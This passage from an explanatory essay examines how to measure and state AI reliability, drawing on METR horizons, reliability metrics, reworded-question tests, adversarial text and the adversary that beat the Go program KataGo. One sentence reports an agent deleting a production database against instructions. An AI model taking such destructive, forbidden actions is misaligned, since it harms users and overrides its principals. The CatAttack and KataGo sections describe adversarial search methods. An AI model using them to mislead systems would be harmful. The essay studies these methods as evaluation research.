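Compared with the constant-hazard model, Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks and better on long ones. Part of the difference could come from how METR fits its curve. The 80 per cent point lies where Fithian found difficulty almost flat, so a small change in a model's ability can move the horizon a long way. But other models show the same pattern. METR's figures put the ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon at roughly 0.15 for GPT-4 and, before the correction of March 2026, at 0.07 for Opus 4.6. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads an 80 per cent horizon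 of 4 hours for Mythos Preview from METR's chart, at most a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours or more.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest why the ratio is so low. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for GPT-5, it would have had a 40 to 63 per cent chance of success on each task around its horizon. In six attempts, it would have succeeded every time or failed every time on fewer than one task in ten, but it did so on about two thirds of them. Some two-hour tasks are easy for the model and others are beyond it, so the risk of failure depends heavily on the task.

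A mixture of easy and hard tasks lowers the ratio even if each task has a constant hazard. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour for some model, and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The model's overall success rate falls to 80 per cent at about 40 minutes and to 50 per cent at about three hours, a ratio of 0.22. Most of the early failures come from the first group. Successes on long tasks come mostly from the second, so the success rate then falls more slowly.

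Agents can also notice and correct mistakes, whereas Ord's formula treats every failure as final. The formula should work best for a long series of similar steps in which any mistake ruins the result. METR excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces, so it doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem.

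The constant-hazard model is therefore a useful starting point for a single procedure, but it would have been misleading for choosing tasks for Opus 4.5. It predicts success four times in five on tasks of an hour and a half, while the curve through METR's figures gives about two in three. The only reliable way to find a high-reliability horizon seems to be to measure success on the short tasks themselves.

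### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Even an exact success rate doesn't show how serious the failures are, which matters to users. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A benchmark that only counts failures would give this the same weight as an answer in the wrong format.

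Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and found four recurring concerns. An agent should behave the same way when someone runs it again (consistency), keep working when conditions change (robustness), recognise when it is likely to fail (predictability), and do little harm when it fails (safety). They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

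The main metric of consistency uses the agent's success rate p on each task over repeated runs. The task gets a score of

(2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>,

and the metric is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always or never completes scores 1, while one it completes half the time scores 0. In the earlier multiplication example, both models solved 80 per cent of the problems on average. The one that was unsure of 20 problems would score 0.80 and the one that always gave the same result would score 1. (Yao and colleagues' pass^k would also separate these two models, but it rewards only success.) The other metrics of consistency compare the actions an agent takes from run to run, their order, and how much the cost varies.

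Robustness is the ratio of two success rates,

accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this for three kinds of change: faults such as a tool that stops responding, harmless changes to the environment such as a new date format, and instructions in different words. They leave deliberate attacks out of their study.

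For predictability, the agent has to state how confident it is in each result. The overall measure is the Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues turn round so that higher is better:

1 − average of (c − y)<sup>2</sup>,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Take an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If it always claims to be certain, it scores 0.80. If it always states a confidence of 80 per cent, it scores 0.84. Its confidence is then right on average, but it gives the user no help in deciding which results to check. An agent that was certain of its successes and equally certain of its failures would score 1. Two further metrics measure separately whether the confidence is right on average and whether it is higher for successes than for failures.

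The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations).

A language model acting as judge looks for violations, such as exposing personal data or doing something destructive. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that did something highly damaging in one task out of a hundred would score 0.99, and so would one that committed a minor violation in four of them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that good behaviour elsewhere doesn't hide a rare catastrophe. But as the example shows, the safety score can also hide one, so readers need to see the frequency and severity of violations separately.

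The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues calculated it on two benchmarks for 15 models released over 24 months. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The leading developers' models had similar scores, so the problem doesn't seem to come from one company's methods. Rabanser and colleagues think consistency and predictability most need research.

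Newer agents can fail less often than older ones despite this result, because Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy. An agent whose success rate improves from 10 to 90 per cent on every task scores 0.64 for consistency before and after, although it now fails a ninth as often. Most users would call that agent more reliable, and they would be right under the definition that bases reliability claims on a success rate.

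The Brier score, by contrast, can overstate an improvement in reliability. If an agent always claims to be certain, its score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 when its accuracy rises from 60 to 90 per cent, even though it has learned nothing about when it will fail. Greater accuracy alone can raise this part of the overall score, so the small improvement in the overall score is a little more worrying than it looks. Someone choosing an agent would do better to look at the separate metrics than at the average, as Rabanser and colleagues also recommend.

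### Two users of one model

Zhao argues that a model has no reliability of its own, apart from some use. In engineering, reliability is the ability to do what is required without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. For a program that either fails or works on each possible input, the chance that it fails on the next one is

Σ (probability that the user sends input x) × (1 if the program fails on x, otherwise 0).

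A language model may succeed only some of the time on the same input, so its failure rate on that input replaces the 1 or 0. The first factor is the user's operational profile.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research work by themselves, and the success rate varied greatly with the kind of task. To try this on those real rates, suppose two researchers divide their requests as follows.

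| Kind of work | Agents' success rate | Share of Ana's requests | Share of Ben's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 per cent | 80 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Launching training runs | 35 per cent | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Writing code for the software that runs finished models | 25 per cent | none | 60 per cent |

Assuming their tasks are typical of each kind, Ana's agent succeeds about 70 per cent of the time and Ben's about 33 per cent. Ana can truthfully say that her agent is right more than twice as often as it is wrong, while Ben sees his fail about two-thirds of the time. Their opinions differ because their jobs involve different kinds of task.

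They may also have different requirements. Suppose that in a tenth of the runs it monitors successfully, the agent spots every problem but raises the alarm too late for Ana to save the run. If she counts a late warning as a failure, her figure falls to about 64 per cent, but a colleague who reads the reports only in the morning would still count 70.

The same reasoning applies to a dispute about METR's chart. Naam estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, and concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. Horizons estimated from METR's data would be 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. This is a serious warning to anyone who plans a project from the chart. But the longer figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and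 faulty tools. People inside a company also know its code, so work that takes them 16 minutes might take METR's freelancers much longer. Naam mentions that this difference could be as much as tenfold, which would still leave a gap. METR's horizon can be correct for self-contained programming tasks but wrong for an OpenAI researcher's daily work.

### Finding faults and estimating failures

Many benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often a model will fail for a user, because their authors chose questions for their difficulty. Zhao compares this to a driving instructor who makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres she finds hardest, whereas an examiner checks how she drives in ordinary traffic. Engineers call the instructor's kind of testing debug testing and the examiner's kind acceptance testing. A model that does badly in debug testing can still pass acceptance testing.

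The number of faults that testers find in software is a poor guide to how often a user will encounter one. Edward Adams studied nine large IBM software products and found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

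Difficult questions can still contribute to an estimate if the tester knows how common they are in use. Suppose handwritten invoices make up half of a test but only 5 per cent of the invoices an office receives, and the rest are printed. A model that reads 98 per cent of printed invoices and 80 per cent of handwritten ones would score 89 per cent on the test. If the tester weights the two groups by their share of the office's invoices, the expected success rate is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 80, or about 97 per cent. Testing extra handwritten invoices gives a more precise success rate for that group, and the weights stop them from distorting the overall rate.

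### What a reliability claim has to state

A claim about future use has to specify more than other capability claims do. Zhao asks testers to add how sure they are of the figure and which version of the service it covers.

A reliability figure also needs a unit. If a customer-service model gives a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, independently of its other answers, then about 18 per cent of conversations with 20 answers will contain at least one wrong answer. From the same records, a company could advertise 99 per cent reliability by counting answers, and a consumer group could report 82 per cent by counting conversations. For a system that runs continuously, failures per hour may be a better measure than either.

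Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reduce the requirements to three: a definition of failure, the range of conditions under which the system will operate, and documented evidence. Their definition of failure is stricter than most because it includes correct answers reached through invalid reasoning, since the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time. That makes sense if someone will rely on the reasoning, but it requires judging whether the reasoning is valid, which Wen and colleagues found too laborious to do by hand.

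Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system recognises that it can't support an answer and hands the request over to a person. This rewards behaviour that most users want, but on this measure alone, a system that handed over every request would be perfectly reliable. Anyone who counts these cases as successes should therefore also report the share of requests that the system handles itself. If a system hands over 40 of 100 requests and gets 57 of the other 60 right, its reliability is 97 per cent by this rule, but it has answered only 57 per cent of the requests correctly itself.

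The evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want testers to repeat the affected tests whenever a prompt, tool, model or policy changes, since the earlier results came from a different system. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. Some of that rise may reflect changes in the tasks researchers gave the agents. Either way, anyone who used the March figure in October to decide whether to delegate such a task would have underestimated the success rate by half.

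## Do failures found by rewording or by an adversary count?

A tester can find a failure by changing the names in a question, or by training a second AI system for months to beat the one being tested. The harder the tester has searched, the less we can infer from a single failure about how often the model fails in ordinary use. But a thorough search can also find weaknesses that ordinary use would never reveal.

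### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the names and numbers in questions, one of the mildest changes possible. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and filled in each template 50 times, which produced 50 tests of 100 questions each. They gave these tests to 25 models, most of them small, with eight solved examples in every prompt.

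Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, got 87 per cent of the original questions right but averaged 79.1 per cent on the new versions. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88 to 82.1 per cent. GPT-4o stayed at 95 per cent and OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 93 to 94.5 per cent, so the paper's claim that every model did worse isn't quite right. Changing only the names usually made less difference than changing the numbers.

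Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original questions were in the models' training data. The new numbers may also have made the questions a little harder, since more of the answers had three digits. The researchers checked this for Gemma 2 9B, which got 98.9 per cent of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the new versions. If a solution takes four calculations and any error makes the final answer wrong, that difference would account for about two of the eight points the model lost.

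### Could the drop be luck?

Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected in 2025 that many of these differences were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, but it comes from only 100 questions, so it is uncertain too. They later revised their paper and accepted that their results are not significant on Ivanova's assumptions.

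Gemma 2 9B is a close case. If we treat the original and reworded questions as independent samples, as in the test Ivanova prefers, its drop of 7.9 points is about 1.9 times the standard error, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But the samples aren't independent, because every new question is a version of an old one. We can instead treat the original test as one more version and see how unusual its score is. The model's scores on the 50 new tests had a standard deviation of 3 points, so its original score of 87 is about 2.6 standard deviations above their average. Luck would produce a score that high less than once in 200 tests.

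That is fairly good evidence that Gemma does better with the original wording, although its drop was one of the larger ones among 25 models. Of these, 21 scored more than one standard deviation higher on the original questions than on the new versions. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers, every model would score higher on them.

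Mirzadeh and colleagues also made much of the variation between the 50 new tests. Gemma's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, although only names and numbers had changed. But if the model had a 79.1 per cent chance on every question, luck alone would give a standard deviation of

√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 4.1 points,

which is more than the 3 points observed. The variation is therefore no sign of unusual fragility.

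The researchers reply that luck shouldn't affect the results. In their view, when only the names change, a "true reasoner" should answer every version of a question correctly or none. Gemma often got some versions right and others wrong, as models did on brittle questions in Faghih and colleagues' experiments.

This reply replaces a claim about reliability with a claim about every rewording of a question. The researchers admit that people make mistakes too, but believe such mistakes are very rare on questions this easy. They may be right, but they offer no data on people to compare with the models' results.

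### Alice's brother

A tester can largely rule out luck by asking each version many times. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, using a problem they call "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister.

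The four versions of the problem differed only in their numbers, all of them seven or less. GPT-4 answered each version 60 times with each type of prompt. It was nearly always right on one version and hardly ever right on another, a difference too large to be due to luck. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o got 59 per cent right, Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent and GPT-4 48 per cent. Most other models scored below 40 per cent, and many never gave a correct answer.

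Nezhurina and colleagues then looked for an auxiliary factor. They kept the sentence about Alice's brothers and sisters but asked easier questions, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Models that had almost always failed the original did well on these, so they could read the numbers, add them up and remember that Alice is a girl. But they couldn't reliably see that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

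Someone who had tested only one version would have concluded that GPT-4 could solve the problem, or that it couldn't, depending on which version it was. Either conclusion would have been wrong about the problem in general, even though repeating the test on that version would have seemed to confirm it.

Nezhurina and colleagues published the original problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved it nearly every time but did badly on an unpublished variation that mentioned both Alice and a brother called Bob. The researchers suspect that the published problem had got into the model's training data. To show that this could produce the same pattern, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original problem. Its score on the original rose from almost zero to a high level, but its score on the variation stayed low. The experiment shows that their explanation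 is possible, but the problem had very little time to enter the training data before Claude's release.

Models trained to reason did better, though many were still inconsistent. The table compares their scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems, with their scores on a version of the problem with friends in place of siblings.

| Model | MATH-500 | Problem about friends |
|---|---|---|
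| s1.1-32B | 89.0 per cent | 69.8 per cent |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 per cent | 58.8 per cent |
| o1-mini | 90.0 per cent | 52.9 per cent |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

The last model scored so close to zero that it was probably making the same mistake every time rather than slipping at random. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, averaged above 70 per cent across this problem and two harder ones, and changing the numbers made little difference to its score. The leading systems of 2026 are much newer than any model in these experiments, so these results may not apply to them.

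Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are not very varied. They all depend on noticing that a person belongs to the group someone else is counting. A model that misses this has a real gap, but its failure rate on these questions doesn't show how often it fails on simple mathematics problems in general.

### Adding in base nine

A tester can also change the rules of a task so that the method stays the same but the correct answer changes. In base nine, for example, the number after 8 is written as 10, so 5 + 6 is written as 12, meaning one nine and two ones. Somebody who understands carrying should be able to add this way after a little practice, while somebody who has memorised ordinary sums will get it wrong.

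Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks on this idea in *Reasoning or Reciting?* and tested GPT-4 and three other models. The table gives some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers, in base ten or base nine | 98 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Work out what a Python program does, with list positions counted from 0 or from 1 | 74 per cent | 25 per cent |
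| Judge whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops in their usual places or swapped | 88 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Complete a set in the card game SET, with the usual rule for numbers or a changed one | 100 per cent | 61 per cent |

Guessing would get half of the chess questions right, so GPT-4 had almost no success with the swapped pieces.

Misunderstanding the new rules can explain only a small part of GPT-4's drop in performance. The researchers tested this by asking it easier questions that depended on the rules, such as which number comes next in base nine. It got 90 per cent of these right, and it always gave the correct starting positions of the swapped chess pieces.

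But with 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 39 to 88 per cent in base nine and from 60 to 99.9 per cent in base eight. A tester who stopped at 39 per cent would have greatly underestimated what the model could do. The improvement fits Wu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. GPT-4 also did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven, which are rarely used.

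These failures count against the claim that GPT-4 gets all its base-ten sums right by a general method that works equally well in any base, but not against the claim that it can add two-digit numbers, if that means numbers in base ten. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt if they had enough time, but they didn't test people. They also concede that some of the changed tasks may be inherently harder, since sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average.

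### Five small kiwis

A tester can also add something intended to mislead, rather than changing a question at random. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has, and the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller ones still count. Both o1-mini and a small Llama model subtracted the five and answered 185.

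Remarks like this lowered scores much more than new names and numbers had. GPT-4o dropped from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent, o1-preview, the best of the models tested, from 92.7 to 77.4, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7 to 18. Most of the models tried did little better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the misleading remark.

Some of the remarks are unfair. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader may well take the "if" to mean that it matters. People learn at school that every number in a mathematics problem is there for a reason, and many might subtract the donated loaves as the models did. Without scores from people, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from unfair remarks.

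Other failures are harder to excuse. When asked what Liam should pay for school supplies today, and told that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, o1-preview took 10 per cent off today's prices.

These results matter to users whatever they show about reasoning. Real letters and reports are full of irrelevant details, so a model that uses every number it is given will often make mistakes on them. Users whose questions include only relevant details would see few of these mistakes.

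### Questions chosen because a model fails

Some testers keep only the questions that a model gets wrong. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 questions, one attempt each, and it fails 50. The tester then publishes those 50 as a new benchmark, on which the model scores zero.

If the model had a 95 per cent chance of success on every question, the 50 failures were bad luck, and it will get about 95 per cent of them right on a second attempt. If it always fails those 50 questions and always solves the others, it will get none of them right the second time. The first test gives the same result in both cases, so the tester has to repeat the failed questions before calling them hard.

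Choosing questions that one model fails also makes comparisons with other models unfair. A second model might always fail a different 50 of the 1,000 questions. It would be as accurate as the first on the full set, but it would get a perfect score on the new benchmark.

Meghana Rajeev and colleagues used selection more carefully in their 2025 CatAttack study. They had one language model propose short pieces of irrelevant text to add to mathematics problems, and kept those that made a cheaper model give wrong answers. When they added the same text to problems for stronger reasoning models, those models also made more mistakes. Because the researchers searched on one model and measured the effect on others, the result shows that the added text raises the error rate, and isn't just a collection of the stronger models' unlucky answers. Someone whose questions never contain such text has no reason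 to expect the higher rate.

### The opponent that beat KataGo

The most thorough search for failures so far discussed in this dispute comes from the board game Go. Go programs are not language models, but they make a good test case. We can measure their strength independently, from games against professionals and other programs, so nobody can dismiss a surprising failure by saying that the program was weak to begin with.

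In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo was the strongest program available to the public. Before each move, it uses a neural network to examine an adjustable number of possible continuations, called visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, rather than against itself as most Go programs do in training, and learned only from its own moves. It could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's move in any position, which helped it to plan.

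The adversary first succeeded by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked 99.9 per cent of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead. One could blame a peculiarity of the rules for this failure, and a simple restriction on passing stopped the attack completely.

The researchers added that restriction and trained a new adversary, which found a better trick. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically thinks it has more than a 99 per cent chance of winning until just before it loses the stones. The new adversary also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing:

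| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3 per cent of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82 per cent of 50 |
| 10 million | 72 per cent of 50 |

With 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on an expensive home computer.

The adversary is weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it. This matters to Wang and colleagues because a program that beat KataGo by playing better would show only that KataGo isn't perfect. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

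People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, which would normally make it almost certain to win. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

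### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a few of its practice games with an attack on a ring already under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against a defended version of KataGo with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had practised much longer. A newly trained adversary won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another adversary used an unrelated trick against a slightly earlier version. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from capturing one back. This adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512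 visits, but the trick worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

For nine rounds, they also trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. When it could look ahead, the final KataGo nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary, trained against that version, won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which had not been part of the earlier rounds, won 81 per cent at 512 visits after training with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made KataGo harder to beat.

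Finally, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of neural network was to blame. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make it bad at judging a large ring. They trained a strong program with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, but it still lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary adapted to it, even with 65,536 visits. They now suspect that the problem is how these programs learn, because a program that practises only against itself may never be led to explore such positions.

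### What do the defeats show about KataGo?

On one view, a failure like this shows that the program never learned the concept in question. Tseng and colleagues come close to this view when they say that the best Go programs fail to represent ring-shaped groups, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. Their claim has strong evidence behind it, because the mistake recurs in many positions and against different opponents, and training on examples removes it only for rings much like those in the examples. But KataGo has clearly learned Go, since it beats everyone who doesn't know the trick.

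The view is harder to defend when applied to people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues slightly altered photographs to mislead image-recognition programs. People who saw the pictures for only a fraction of a second also made more mistakes. Nobody would say that those people had never learned what a cat is, since they can usually recognise one if they have longer to look. Time makes less difference to KataGo, which still lost 72 per cent of its games when it examined 10 million continuations per move. A failure that persists when a system has plenty of time is better evidence of a missing concept than one that appears only when the system is rushed.

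Others say that adversarial failures don't lower average ability. This is true of KataGo, whose results against ordinary opponents didn't change when the attack became public. It is also true of people, who recognise their friends just as well even though researchers can mislead them with altered pictures.

But an adversary can change the average by changing how often each kind of input comes up. Suppose a Go program wins 99 per cent of ordinary games and 10 per cent of games against players who know the trick. If one opponent in a hundred knows it, the program wins about 98 per cent overall. If one in five knows it, the same program wins only about 81 per cent, because its operational profile has changed. Language models on the internet face the same problem, since anyone who finds a prompt that misleads them can post it for others to copy.

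On the remaining view, adversarial failures count only when the claim or the intended use includes adversaries. This handles both cases. The claim that people can recognise animals in photographs is about ordinary viewing, so altered pictures shown for an instant don't refute it. Go is a contest in which the opponent may make any legal move, so the claim that KataGo reliably beats human players has to cover opponents who look for its weaknesses. By that standard, the claim was false, because a person beat it more than 90 per cent of the time. A professional who uses KataGo to review her own games relies on a weaker claim, and for her the failures hardly matter unless a large ring of stones appears on the board.

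This view is the most convincing of the three about reliability claims. It is incomplete about competence, because an adversary can reveal how a system gets its answers even if the system will never face one in use. People played and analysed with KataGo for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses, so ordinary games gave almost no information about whether KataGo understood large rings.

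### How many tries did it take?

A failure found by searching is weaker evidence of a high failure rate than one on a question chosen in advance. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time, independently on each question, will fail at least once in 100 tries with probability

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4 per cent.

The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure for other success rates.

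| Success rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 40 per cent | 99.4 per cent | practically certain |
| 99 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent | practically certain |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |

Suppose someone posts a wrong answer online without mentioning that it took 100 tries to get one. A model with a 60 per cent success rate would almost certainly give at least one wrong answer in 100 tries, and so would a model with a 95 per cent rate, so the post gives almost no reason to prefer one rate to the other. If the tester had chosen a single question in advance, the same wrong answer would have favoured the lower rate by 8 to 1, as in the earlier calculation. Readers can tell these situations apart only if they know how many tries there were and how many failed.

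The calculation works only if the tries are like random draws. An adversary who learns from each reply will usually find a failure sooner, so the number of tries measures how hard the failure was to find rather than how often it happens. That difficulty is still worth reporting. Tseng and colleagues treat it as one kind of robustness, since a program that takes a great deal of computing power to beat is safer than one that anyone can beat with little.

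A search that finds no weakness can be informative if it was good enough to find one. KataGo's long record against ordinary opponents was poor evidence that it had no weaknesses. A clean record against freshly trained adversaries would have been much better evidence, but none of the defended versions had one.

### Which failures are worth following up

The simplest way to deal with a failure found by searching is to treat it as a guess about what the model can't do, and test the guess on new questions. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in 100 tries, on a question with an irrelevant number in it. The tester writes 50 new questions with irrelevant numbers, and the model fails 20 of them. Even a failure rate of 5 per cent would produce only two or three. The tester has found a class of error, so it no longer matters how long the first example took to find.

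The same problem can arise with whole classes of question. Suppose a tester tries 20 kinds of question, with 50 examples of each, and the model's true failure rate is 5 per cent on every kind. At least one kind will more likely than not show six or more failures. A report that mentioned only that kind would put its failure rate at 12 per cent or more. The tester should therefore say how many kinds they tried, or test the worst one again with new examples.

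A class of errors is more serious if people can describe it well enough to predict the next failure. Pelrine could do this with KataGo after studying the adversary's games. Nobody could have predicted much from the accidental double space in one of Ullman's altered stories. It also matters whether the class is likely to come up in use, and how much harm a failure would do. Irrelevant details in a customer's letter are common, while large rings in Go were rare until players learned to create them. (When an adversary's prompt brings out a dangerous ability, the attempt is a success for the purposes of the capability claim, and one may be enough.)

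Fixing one failure doesn't show that the model will handle similar cases. The defended versions of KataGo beat the adversaries they had trained against but lost to new ones that used slightly different rings. A developer who corrects a model's answer about Oliver's kiwis should test it on remarks that weren't in the training examples, preferably written by someone trying to make it fail.

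## Who has to prove what?

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about what a model can do, because each thinks the other has to supply the missing evidence. The burden of proof determines which side must supply evidence and which conclusion stands if neither does.

In a scientific dispute, researchers can usually correct a wrong answer later. People who give a model a job, or decide whether to release it, have to act before the dispute is settled, so they also have to consider the consequences of each kind of mistake.

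### Starting from doubt

Psychologists who study animals have argued about the burden of proof since the nineteenth century. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon, that nobody should attribute an animal's behaviour to a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one could explain it. Morgan's own dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, but someone who saw only the finished trick might think that the dog understood latches.

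Under the canon, we should consider whether a language model is relying on memorised text or a crude shortcut before we credit it with reasoning. Ullman's sceptical hypothesis about theory of mind has the same form.

Melanie Mitchell, who tested models on shuffled alphabets with Martha Lewis, defends this kind of doubt. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 keynote at a machine-learning conference, she retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He answered correctly even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been using small changes in the questioner's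 expression to decide when to stop tapping.

Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely run controls like Pfungst's. Her own group gave o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another, and asked for both the finished grid and the rule. When their grids were right, the models stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. Scoring the grids alone would therefore have made the models look more like people than they were. The result is only suggestive, since a model may describe its own method badly.

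Psychologists are just as suspicious of claims about babies. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill. One character pushed it to the top and another pushed it back down, and nearly all the infants reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber had bounced happily at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they moved the bouncing to the other scenes, the infants preferred the character who pushed the climber down. The first group replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

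The doubters in that dispute named a cause and then tested it. Somebody who blames a model's failure on the test has to meet the same standard. Somebody who says that a model "has probably just memorised it" has named a cause but not yet tested it.

Morgan's canon is less helpful when it is unclear which explanation is simpler. Crediting chimpanzees with human-like causal reasoning adds a mental process, but may require fewer evolutionary changes, since they are our close relatives. Similarly, a language model that had stored the products of all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers would be more complicated than one that had learned long multiplication. Morgan also warned that a simple explanation need not be true.

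The canon works best when we already know the simpler process exists. Researchers have often found language models repeating memorised answers, so it makes sense to rule out memorisation before claiming anything more sophisticated. If nobody can describe a simpler process that would produce the observed answers, a general preference for simplicity is a weak reason to deny the ability.

The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports a different reason for doubt, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When a person does something intellectually difficult, we can assume that she can also do many related things, but Brooks thinks we can't assume this of a machine. The uneven results in earlier sections, such as GPT-4's sums in base ten and base nine, support him. His point limits how far we can generalise from a success, but it gives no reason to doubt the success itself.

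### Starting from appearances

Grzankowski and colleagues start from the opposite position. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's explanation of Alan Turing's test. If we had exchanged letters with someone for a lifetime, we would be sure that our pen-pal had a mind, even if we had never met. It would be arbitrary to change our view only because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine.

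They conclude that we should ascribe mental states to something that appears to have them until we find a defeater, a special reason to think the appearance is misleading. Possible defeaters include failures on altered questions and facts about how the model works or how developers trained it, as when someone objects that a language model is "just predicting the next token".

Explaining a model's output as next-token prediction defeats the claim that the model has an ability only if the two explanations compete and the first is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they usually compete. We can explain a person's behaviour by her beliefs or by the activity of her nerve cells, and most people accept both explanations. Predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, so a model could learn arithmetic as a way of predicting tokens.

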